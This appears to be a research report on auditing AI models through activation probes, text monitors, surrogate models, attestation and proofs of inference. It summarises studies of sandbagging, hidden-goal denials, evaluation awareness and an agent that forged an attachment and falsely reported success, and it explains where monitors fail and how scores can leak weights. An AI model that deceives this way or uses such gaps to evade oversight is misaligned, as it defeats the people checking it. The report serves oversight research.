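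Goyal and colleagues chose audit tasks with known answers and trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. Access ranged from the model's final output, through its log-probabilities or raw scores, to the activations of more and more layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. They measured data as the number of queries or transcripts, and compute as the number of adjustable parameters in the auditor network. They trained auditors for every combination of access, data and compute, recorded the best score for each, and drew curves through the combinations with equal scores.

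These curves show how many extra queries make up for having less access. If an auditor with little access and 1,000 queries does as well as one with deep access and 100 queries, then 900 extra queries make up for the missing access. If the first auditor never catches up, then no number of extra queries can replace the access.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data |
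|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Reduces the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Reduces the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor network is large enough |
| Detect that a developer has reported the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises AUROC by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but not if the auditor sees only final predictions |
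| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Raises AUROC by about 0.13 with the first layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | Raises AUROC by about 0.17 without activations and 0.06 with them |

The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs and mainly needs enough of them.

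By contrast, activations did help auditors detect false reports. The simulated developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input that the model had placed in the other class with about the same confidence. Auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however much data or compute they had. Activations from the layer nearest the input helped even when auditors already had those from every later layer, probably because that layer retains more information about which input the model processed.

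On average, access to activations helped the auditor detect lies more than extra transcripts did. With 3,000 transcripts and no activations, the auditor reached an AUROC of 0.90. With one layer of activations, it reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. For one of the four models, from Mistral, however, more data could replace the activations. Further layers added little, so an evaluator who wants to detect lies might need to negotiate with the developer for only one layer near the output.

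However, the experiment probably exaggerates what an overseer gains from activations over a good text monitor. The 0.13 gain is over a text-only auditor, a small network that received a compressed count of the tokens in the query and reply. This network had no information about word order and no knowledge of the world. The lies were wrong answers to true-or-false questions that the model could otherwise answer correctly, so a capable language model could catch many of them by checking the facts. Goyal and colleagues did not test the kind of text monitor that companies use.

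The auditors also performed much worse on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the training type to 0.67 on new types. In one new type, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The auditor for Llama, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 0.49 on this type. It did best with log-probabilities alone and got worse as Goyal and colleagues added activations. They suggest that the activations let the auditor learn details specific to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the system prompt that told the model to deceive.

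Limits on access, data and compute can also arise at different points. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved. If a contract had promised them the model's activations but not the right to query it, they could only have replayed existing transcripts.

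### When the evidence is in the text

A probe can score well by detecting information that is already visible in the transcript. Suppose researchers create examples of sandbagging with a system prompt that tells the model to answer questions wrongly on purpose, then train a probe to separate these transcripts from ordinary ones. The activations will differ partly because only the sandbagging prompts contain that instruction. The probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the model's representation of its own underperformance, and it will then fail on a model that sandbags without being told to.

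*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias depend on text that gives the behaviour away, such as a system prompt that asks for it or a chain of thought that discusses it. The paper compares probe scores on data with and without those tokens. Filtering them out is already standard practice in tests of text monitors. Without them, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

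Filtering information out of a probe's input is harder than filtering it out of a text monitor's. Deleting a sentence from the transcript prevents a text monitor from using it. But if the monitored model has already processed the sentence, attention may have carried its content into the activations of later tokens, where it would remain even if the sentence's own activations were removed.

The same researchers therefore also trained model organisms, models with a deliberately implanted flaw, which produced the behaviour without ever putting it into words. The probes' AUROC for bias was 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered data. For sandbagging it was 0.51, barely better than chance, compared with 0.89.

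If the evidence is in the text, a text monitor can use it too, so a high probe score is a weaker argument for deeper access. To support that argument, an evaluator would have to show that the probe still beats a good text monitor when the telltale passages are removed for both. But a probe's failure without those passages does not show that a text monitor would succeed, because the text monitor loses the same evidence.

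Text-based detectors can also learn to recognise which model wrote a text instead of whether the text is deceptive, as Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found with a sandbagging detector in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. The detector classified texts by their embeddings, without access to the monitored model's activations. It caught 89% of cases when the deceptive and honest texts came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model.

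A model's reasoning can be the most useful text for an overseer to read. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 model organisms that reason openly about a secret and then deny it in their answers. One believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. A language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared). Detectors that used activations or log-probabilities reached between 0.50 and 0.65, although they had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the same base models to lie.

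Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the text monitor, because they had used the models' reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Still, an evaluator choosing between raw reasoning and activations for models like these would do better with the reasoning.

### Which properties need activations?

Activations matter least for properties that appear in a model's outputs or actions, such as a fairness gap or sabotage by an AI agent, which has to run commands that a monitor can read. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the assistant states something it knows to be false. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested them on agents with a hidden side task the user had not requested. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, against 0.977 and 0.976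 for the best text monitors.

The difference is larger at a strict threshold. When Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on one large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor. That difference would matter to a company that monitors millions of steps. But the text monitors saw only the agents' actions and not their reasoning, so an overseer who can read the full chain of thought might lose less without activations. Some of the strongest commercial models also did worse as monitors because their providers blocked many requests.

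A second group is false statements about the world, which an overseer can check against other sources if the text monitor knows the facts and will report them. To simulate an overseer whose only text monitors are censored in the same way as the model, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled the answers by reading their text, so an overseer who can use another developer's monitor doesn't need activations for this.

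The argument for access is much stronger when identical text can be honest from one model and a lie from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two model organisms that both denied having a certain hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a text monitor had no basis for telling them apart, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Seven of the eight organisms in this part of the study came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done poorly on such models. More varied training data and more complex probes probably explain much of the improvement, although the two papers use different measures.

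Even here, an overseer may not need activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the log-probabilities of the replies "No" and "Yes". The difference between them had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe. A developer could return these two log-probabilities for each question without revealing any activations. Relying on them would be premature, though, because a developer might train a model to deny its goals more confidently, and nobody has shown whether activations would withstand that training better.

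An overseer with access to activations can still miss a goal that the model pursues only in some contexts, and better probes may not fix this. One of the organisms promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has a hidden goal in this role. An evaluator who tested only the free version would therefore miss the goal, even with access to activations.

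Silent evaluation awareness, like a hidden goal, may not show up in the transcript. Detecting it is one of the more plausible reasons to give evaluators access to activations, but also one of the hardest to verify. To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need cases where they know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that establishing this is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from beliefs that show up in at least some setting. They have no labelled examples of beliefs that never show up, which are the ones an overseer without activations would be most likely to miss.

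The ability to retrain a model may be the most useful kind of access for detecting sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Some of the models showed no sign of underperforming on purpose in their reasoning or outputs. Probes did relatively well, but the first team was able to cause false alarms. Fine-tuning was the most effective method because it could bring out hidden abilities, but it was not conclusive, since some honest models improved by a similar amount.

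## Can outsiders get probe readings without holding the weights?

A developer can keep its weights secret and still provide probe readings, either by computing the scores itself or by letting outsiders run code on its machines. An overseer who gets no cooperation can have an open model read the transcript and probe that model instead.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the probe | Who runs it | What the outsider receives | In use by December 2026? |
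|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports on itself | Developer | Developer | Published results | Yes |
| The developer runs an outsider's test | Outsider, as labelled text or a finished probe | Developer | Scores | No public example at a frontier developer |
| Remote execution | Outsider | Outsider's code, on a hosted model | Results the host permits | Yes, for open models |
| Work on the developer's premises | Outsider or developer | Outsider, on company computers | Findings the agreement allows out | Yes, in a few cases |
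| Surrogate model | Outsider | Outsider | Everything, but about a different model | Yes, in research |

### When the developer runs the test

A developer that reports on its own model chooses the examples, fits the probe, sets the threshold and decides what to publish. Readers know only from Anthropic's own disclosure that its probe for evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview was noisy. They have to trust that the examples represent the behaviour, that the company tested the checkpoint it names, and that it reported unflattering runs. Charnock and colleagues argue that giving outsiders stable access to one version of a model would let them repeat such tests and prevent developers from publishing only their best runs.

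An auditor has more control if it designs the test and the developer only runs it. The auditor writes and labels a set of texts, then sends the developer one batch with labels for training a probe and another without labels for testing it. The developer runs both batches through the model, records the activations at an agreed layer and token position, and trains the probe on the labelled batch by an agreed method. It then returns the probe's score for each test text, and the auditor compares these scores with the labels it withheld. The developer can't tune the probe to labels it doesn't have, although its staff could guess many of them by reading the texts.

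The auditor could also send a finished probe, but would first need activations from the same version of the model to fit it. The auditor and the developer also have to agree on numerical precision. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) report that AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when they accidentally ran probes at a different precision from the one used to fit them.

In both versions, the auditor has to trust that the scores came from the right checkpoint. Simple arithmetic provides a partial check. Suppose the auditor sends three probes with no offset, whose weights are u, v and u + v. For any activation h,

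(u + v)·h = u·h + v·h

so the score for u + v must equal the sum of the other two. A developer that made up each score separately would fail this check. But it would pass if it ran a different model of the same width, or invented one vector and computed all three scores from that.

The published terms of the 2026 agreements with outside assessors don't mention tests of this kind.

### Running the auditor's own code

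Remote execution lets an auditor revise a test without asking the developer to carry out each step. The auditor writes a program that specifies the inputs, the layers to read and the calculation to perform. The host runs the program alongside the model and returns only the results its rules permit. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call this "de facto white-box" access, because evaluators can run any process on the system without copying its parameters. NNsight and NDIF already make remote execution possible for open models, but it is still a proposal for closed frontier models.

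Scores can reveal the activations behind them, so the host has to choose its rules carefully. An auditor who may send any probe can set the first number in w to 1 and the rest to 0. With no offset, the score equals the first number of the activation. Repeating this for each position recovers the whole activation, which takes 4,096 probes if it has 4,096 numbers. Banning probes that look suspicious would not help much, since any 4,096 linearly independent probes give enough equations to solve for the activation. The host could instead limit the number of probes per text, round the scores, add random noise, or release only summary figures such as an AUROC. All of these also make the auditor's results less detailed.

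Secure enclaves, which are protected environments inside a computer, could let an auditor run a secret test on a developer's secret model. Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. They expect such privacy tools will have to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large computations.

An auditor on the developer's premises can see the activations directly. The developer might provide a computer with no outside connection and an account that expires after the visit. The auditor brings labelled texts, fits the probes, and investigates surprising results. The developer reviews anything the auditor wants to take away before it leaves the building. The auditor doesn't have to accept scores that someone else computed, but still depends on the developer to load the checkpoint that customers use and to supply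 complete records.

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "preferred but currently unfeasible". Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI suggests that it is now feasible for at least one team, but does not suggest that a developer would give the same access to an evaluator whose main job is to judge it.

### Probing an open model that reads the transcript

A surrogate is an open-weight model that reads another model's finished transcript. The overseer runs labelled transcripts through the surrogate, fits a probe to the surrogate's activations, and uses that probe to score new transcripts. The developer supplies only text, so the overseer mainly has to trust that the text is complete.

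The surrogate's activations depend only on that text. If x is the transcript and g(x) is the surrogate's activation, the score is

w·g(x) + b

and two models that write the same transcript get the same score, whatever they computed while writing it. A surrogate that read identical denials from the two models in the hidden-goal test by Hollinsworth and colleagues could not tell which was the lie.

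An experiment by Oldfield and colleagues shows that activations can contain information that is missing from the text. They added a random vector to a model's activations or subtracted it, and trained a monitor with access to the internal states to tell which they had done. The monitor succeeded, although the text it saw contained no clue. A surrogate model given only the text could not have told the two cases apart.

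#### Tests on false and unsupported answers

A surrogate can still do well when the property being probed concerns how one part of a transcript relates to another. Rathmayr and colleagues gave open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters a source passage, a question and another model's answer, then trained probes on the open models' activations to detect claims that the passage did not support. On answers from six models, including the closed GPT-4, the probes' AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894.

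Asking the same open models whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, so the probe extracted more from these small models than a prompt did. But an overseer could use a much stronger text monitor, and a text classifier built for this task already reached 0.864.

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, reached 0.81 to 0.84 on the same benchmark with reader models as small as half a billion parameters. Their explanation is that hallucination depends on how well the answer matches its source, so it matters little which model wrote the answer.

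Some studies compared such outside readings with the activations of the model that generated the answer. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) found that an outside model, even a smaller one, could locate the start of a hallucination at least as well as the generating model's own activations. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), probes on the generating model's activations scored between 0.54 and 0.64, while features from outside that model scored between 0.77 and 0.83. However, the probes read only four evenly spaced layers and may have missed the most informative one.

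A model's own activations are more useful than another model's when the answer depends on what that particular model remembers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They compared probes on the model's own activations with probes on those of other models that read the same question. Across all questions, the model's own activations had little or no advantage, partly because pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions but had no advantage for mathematics.

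This suggests that a surrogate model can supply much of what a probe learns about correctness. It provides little evidence about hidden goals or unstated awareness of being evaluated, because a second model that reads the same text is less likely to form the same internal state in those cases.

#### A test on deceptive agents

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested surrogates on a task closer to real monitoring. They had agents do everyday jobs in simulated apps and looked for cases where an agent's report contradicted what had happened. In one case, an agent was supposed to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original name, sent it, and told the user it had sent the printable label.

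Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on its activations. On transcripts from Gemini models, the probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 runs with such claims. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if errors were independent, about 28% of honest runs would have at least one false alarm at the 2% rate.

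A language model produced the labels by reading the transcripts and comparing the agents' claims with the records. The experiment therefore tests whether a surrogate probe can reproduce a text monitor's judgement, and can't show that the probe detects anything a text monitor would miss. For an overseer, a surrogate with a probe is in effect a text monitor that uses little compute and gives no reasons.

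### Which model produced the scores?

An auditor who relies on a developer's machines also needs to know that the scores came from the model that customers use. The developer might run the audit on a better-behaved version, or serve customers a cheaper one. Customers have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

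A cryptographic commitment makes it harder for a developer to substitute a different model later. The developer publishes a short code computed from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and finding different weights that match it is computationally infeasible. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that commits to its model during an audit, so that it can't quietly switch to another afterwards.

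A commitment alone doesn't show that the committed model did the computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) explains that a developer could commit to a transcript that a different model produced. A commitment also doesn't show that the weights belong to the right product, because, as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) puts it, "a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name". The auditor therefore needs evidence that links the committed weights to each computation, which can come from special hardware or a mathematical proof.

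#### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the steps for an agency that uses AI to judge grant applications. When the protected environment starts, the processor computes a chain of hashes over the program, the weights, the prompt template and the security settings. It signs the chain with a timestamp and a fresh random number included, so that nobody can reuse an old report. An independent verifier then compares the result with a public list of approved hashes.

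For white-box monitoring, the measured software would also have to include the probe and the hook that copies activations. Otherwise the scores could come from the wrong layer of the right model. To confirm that customers use the same model, the verifier would also have to check the machines that serve them.

The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the approved program. Physical attacks are also a concern because the developer or its cloud host keeps the chips in its own buildings. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA does not count sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that confidential computing on its H100 chips protects against. noze also describes a design, published by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines with the expected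 measurements. The two companies called the design a sketch.

#### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets the developer prove that the committed weights turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the weights or requiring the auditor to trust the developer's hardware. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system for open-weight models, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) described a variant meant for ordinary commercial services. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, an earlier system.

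| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights? | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token window, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes | Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No | Solberg |
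| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | Intended, but part of the security argument is unfinished | Song |

FlashProve is fast for its model's size partly because the model, Maverick, uses only about 16 billion parameters per token. Even so, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so proving a million such requests would cost about $64,000.

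An auditor can reduce the computation needed by checking a random sample of responses. If a developer used the wrong model for 1% of its responses, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. FlashProve could prove 300 windows in about 46 minutes on one H100. By default it checks only one token per window, the model's top choice for the next token, but this requires the same computation as a probe that reads the window's last token.

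Sampling works only if the developer can't tell in advance which responses the auditor will check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the developer commits to a log of each response when sending it, which adds about 1 kilobyte per token. The auditor sends queries as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and demands proof. A developer could still refuse after learning which response is under review, so the audit rules need to define what a refusal means.

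The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can vary with how the server groups requests. FlashProve and Sable replace it with exact integer arithmetic. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof would apply to customers' conversations only if the developer served them the integer version, and a probe might need a new threshold for that version. Song wants to avoid this by proving responses from unmodified serving software, but the full proofs so far cover only small models.

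These systems prove which tokens a model produced, but none yet proves a probe score. Proving one would add little computation, because a linear probe needs a few thousand multiplications per token, while a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 32 billion. Sable already commits to the model's intermediate values, so the main work would be adding the probe to the proof and checking that the addition is secure.

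Other methods take less computation but give weaker guarantees. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the activations from a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along randomly chosen paths through the network. It can miss errors outside those paths, and each proof reveals some activations and weights, which a developer of a closed model may not accept.

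### Why developers object

The most serious risk for a developer is theft of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell warn that remote evaluations could attract attackers, including states. In its summary of the 2024 paper on audits, Apollo Research accepts the concern and suggests either a secure room or software that runs the auditor's code without letting anyone copy the model.

A strict limit on output would also help. A malicious program that hid a terabyte of weights in four-byte scores would need 250 billion scores, which would take almost 700 years at a million scores a day. The limit works only if the program can't send data out any other way, so the host still has to isolate it from the network.

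A thief might also try to reconstruct parts of the model from its activations. The vocabulary scores are z = Uh, so someone with the full scores and the final activations for 4,096 suitably varied tokens could solve for the whole matrix U, apart from rounding errors. Developers can prevent this by withholding raw activations and limiting the number of probes per token. The inner layers are harder to recover because they are not simple matrix multiplications. Proofs can also leak information about the weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 of them.

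Trade secrets are harder to protect with software, because evaluators learn things by doing the work. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with several clients could accidentally carry knowledge from one AI company to another. They recommend confidentiality agreements, accounts with minimal permissions, and logs of which files evaluators open. The developer could also identify the layer that scores come from only by a code, so that the evaluator doesn't learn how many layers the model has, but this would make it harder to check that the developer used the right layer.

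When a test uses real conversations, the activations deserve the same privacy protection as the text, because a verbalizer can put them into words. An auditor can avoid this problem by writing its own test texts, but then it can't learn how often the behaviour occurs in practice. Alternatively, the developer can run the auditor's probe on real traffic and release only the number of alarms. This protects users as long as each count covers a large group, but the auditor can't read the flagged conversations to find out how many alarms were false.

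## Does a probe still work after the model is fine-tuned?

Developers usually fine-tune a base model on example conversations, then train it further with rewards, and often keep updating it after release. Each stage changes the weights that produce the activations, so many people think every checkpoint needs a new probe. A developer that has kept its labelled texts can fit one easily. An outside evaluator may have to negotiate for access again and may have only the old probe in the meantime.

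In experiments on open models, a probe fitted to a base model often ranks texts almost as well on a fine-tuned successor. Its threshold carries over less reliably, and in some small models, probes did no better than chance after further training.

### How an update changes a score

A linear probe computes w·h + b. If further training changes a text's activation from h to h + δ, the new score is

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

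so the score changes only by w·δ. In the earlier three-number example, w was (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). An update that adds (1, −2, 0) to an activation changes its score by (2 − 2 + 0)/3 = 0. The activation has moved, but at right angles to w, so the probe returns the same number as before.

A real activation can move in many more directions without changing the probe's score. If it contains 4,096 numbers, there are 4,095 such independent directions, all perpendicular to w. If w has length 1, a change of length L in a random direction typically alters the score by about L/√4096, or L/64. Training does not move activations at random, so this does not guarantee that a probe will keep working, but it helps explain how a model can change considerably without breaking one.

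Activation shifts along w can harm a probe in several ways. If an update moves every activation by the same amount, all scores rise or fall together. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold is in the wrong place. In the first section, a shift of (−2, −1, −2) lowered every score by 3, so the alarm no longer went off.

An update can also increase the spread within each class. Before the update, the harmful examples scored 2.5 and 0.5, and the harmless ones −0.5 and −2.5. If the update doubles each score's distance from its class average, the harmful examples score 3.5 and −0.5, and the harmless ones 0.5 and −3.5. One harmful example now ranks below a harmless one, and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

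Finally, the direction that separates the classes can rotate. The difference between the class means was (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. Suppose it becomes (2, 2, 1), which also has length 3. The class means are as far apart as before, but the gap between the classes' average scores on the old probe falls from 3 to (4 + 2 + 2)/3 = 8/3. The new gap is 8/9 of the original, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, about 27°.

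### How much accuracy should a rotation cost?

Predicting the effect on AUROC requires a measure of how well the scores separate the two classes. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, we can measure this separation by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two average scores divided by σ.

If one subtracts the score of a random negative case from that of a random positive one, the difference also follows a bell curve, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

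AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Rearranging gives d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), so anyone can convert a measured AUROC into a separation.

Now suppose that the successor's two classes form equally large, round clouds of activations, and that a new probe would point straight from one centre to the other. The old probe points in a direction θ degrees away. Projecting the clouds onto the old direction shrinks the distance between their centres by cos θ. Because the clouds are round, their spread is the same in every direction. The old probe should therefore keep a share cos θ of the separation:

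d′(old probe) = d′(new probe) × cos θ

Tsatsos derived this prediction and compared it with measurements, including some from Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. A new probe fitted to the reasoning model had an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 35.1° between the two models, an angle with a cosine of 0.818. Multiplying 2.09 by 0.818 gives a predicted d′ of 1.71 for the old probe, or an AUROC of about 0.886. Its measured AUROC was 0.897.

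The predicted loss is small because AUROC changes slowly near the top of its range. A 60° rotation would reduce it from 0.930 to 0.77, and a 90° rotation would reduce it to 0.5. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so a 35° rotation means the successor has kept most of the original direction.

### Eight successors of four base models

Earlier results had suggested that tools for reading activations can still work after fine-tuning. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. An activation direction that detected the trigger in one agent also worked on agents with other hidden goals, but only if the agents shared a base model.

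The same year, other researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also work on its chat version. These autoencoders break activations down into features that people can interpret more easily. One trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version. But an autoencoder trained on the base version of Gemma v1 2B reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. Tsatsos reviews this work and notes that nobody had tested probes for harmful requests on a reasoning model made by distillation.

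Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: DeepSeek's distilled model and the original developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The distillation is a large intervention, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned each base model on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, its stronger reasoning model.

The training prompts came from XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, a type of prompt absent from its training data. He then tested probes on 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, some toxic and others harmless despite sounding dangerous. The table gives AUROCs for XSTest and, in the last column, the change on OR-Bench.

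| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Old probe on base model | Old probe on successor | New probe on successor | Change for old probe on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
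| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

No old probe lost more than 0.015 on either collection, and most did slightly better on the successor than on the base model. The successors seem to separate safe from unsafe prompts more clearly, which helps even a probe that no longer points in the best direction. A new probe still did better than the old one on XSTest in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, a new probe's advantage reached 0.06 for two instruction-tuned models, but for another the old probe did better.

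These figures do not rule out a loss. The reported intervals allow a loss of 0.045 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the true uncertainty is larger because the eight XSTest results overlap in their training data. The experiment also covers only one distillation recipe.

The angle of rotation was a poor predictor of whether a probe still worked. Distillation rotated the safety direction by 30° to 35° and changed the XSTest AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.010. The two smallest rotations, of about 17°, came with AUROC changes of +0.006 and +0.027. Directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. An auditor would therefore learn more by testing the old probe on labelled prompts than by measuring the angle.

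The old probes also kept more of the separation on the distilled models than the cosine formula predicts: 88% to 98%, compared with 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect. This explanation is tentative, because it rests on four models and the instruction-tuned successors showed no consistent pattern.

#### Did the probes detect harm or alarming words?

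A probe that responded mainly to vocabulary would transfer easily to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning doesn't change the words in the prompt. Tsatsos checked for this by training classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best one, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models and outperformed that classifier in every group of prompts.

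On OR-Bench the text classifier scored 0.640, while the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The lowest score came from the Llama-3.1-8B probe, and its difference from the text classifier was within the margin of error. That probe's good transfer on OR-Bench is weak evidence that a representation of harm survived fine-tuning, because even beforehand the probe was barely detecting more than the wording. The XSTest results are stronger evidence, because both classes contain the same alarming words.

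### Can the old threshold stay?

A probe's AUROC can stay stable even when all its scores shift. Tsatsos ran the probes at their default threshold of zero, where logistic regression gives a prompt a 50% probability of being unsafe. Among the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models, while the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled successors.

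Distillation changed the AUROC on these prompts by no more than 0.042. More harmless prompts crossed the threshold but the ranking stayed similar, so the scores of toxic prompts must mostly have risen as well. An operator who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that the probe still worked, then blocked more harmless requests than before.

The default threshold was already poor before the update. It let through 19% to 41% of the toxic prompts, although it flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. Setting the threshold on labelled data did not solve the problem. On the base models, the threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught at most 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores.

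A change of texts can therefore hurt a probe more than a change of model. In a more extreme example from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), probes trained to tell human-written from AI-written newspaper articles tended to score short human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the Gemma models. Features typical of AI writing in one kind of text were typical of human writing in the other. An evaluator who tests an old probe on a new model and new texts at the same time won't know which change caused a failure.

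### Why the token position matters

Tsatsos's experiment used prompts without chat formatting, and the probe read the last eight tokens of the request itself. In ordinary use, a chat model's prompt has markers after the user's text that introduce the reply, and many probes read the last of these tokens. Laubrock's experiment suggests that a probe reading there is at greater risk of failing after fine-tuning.

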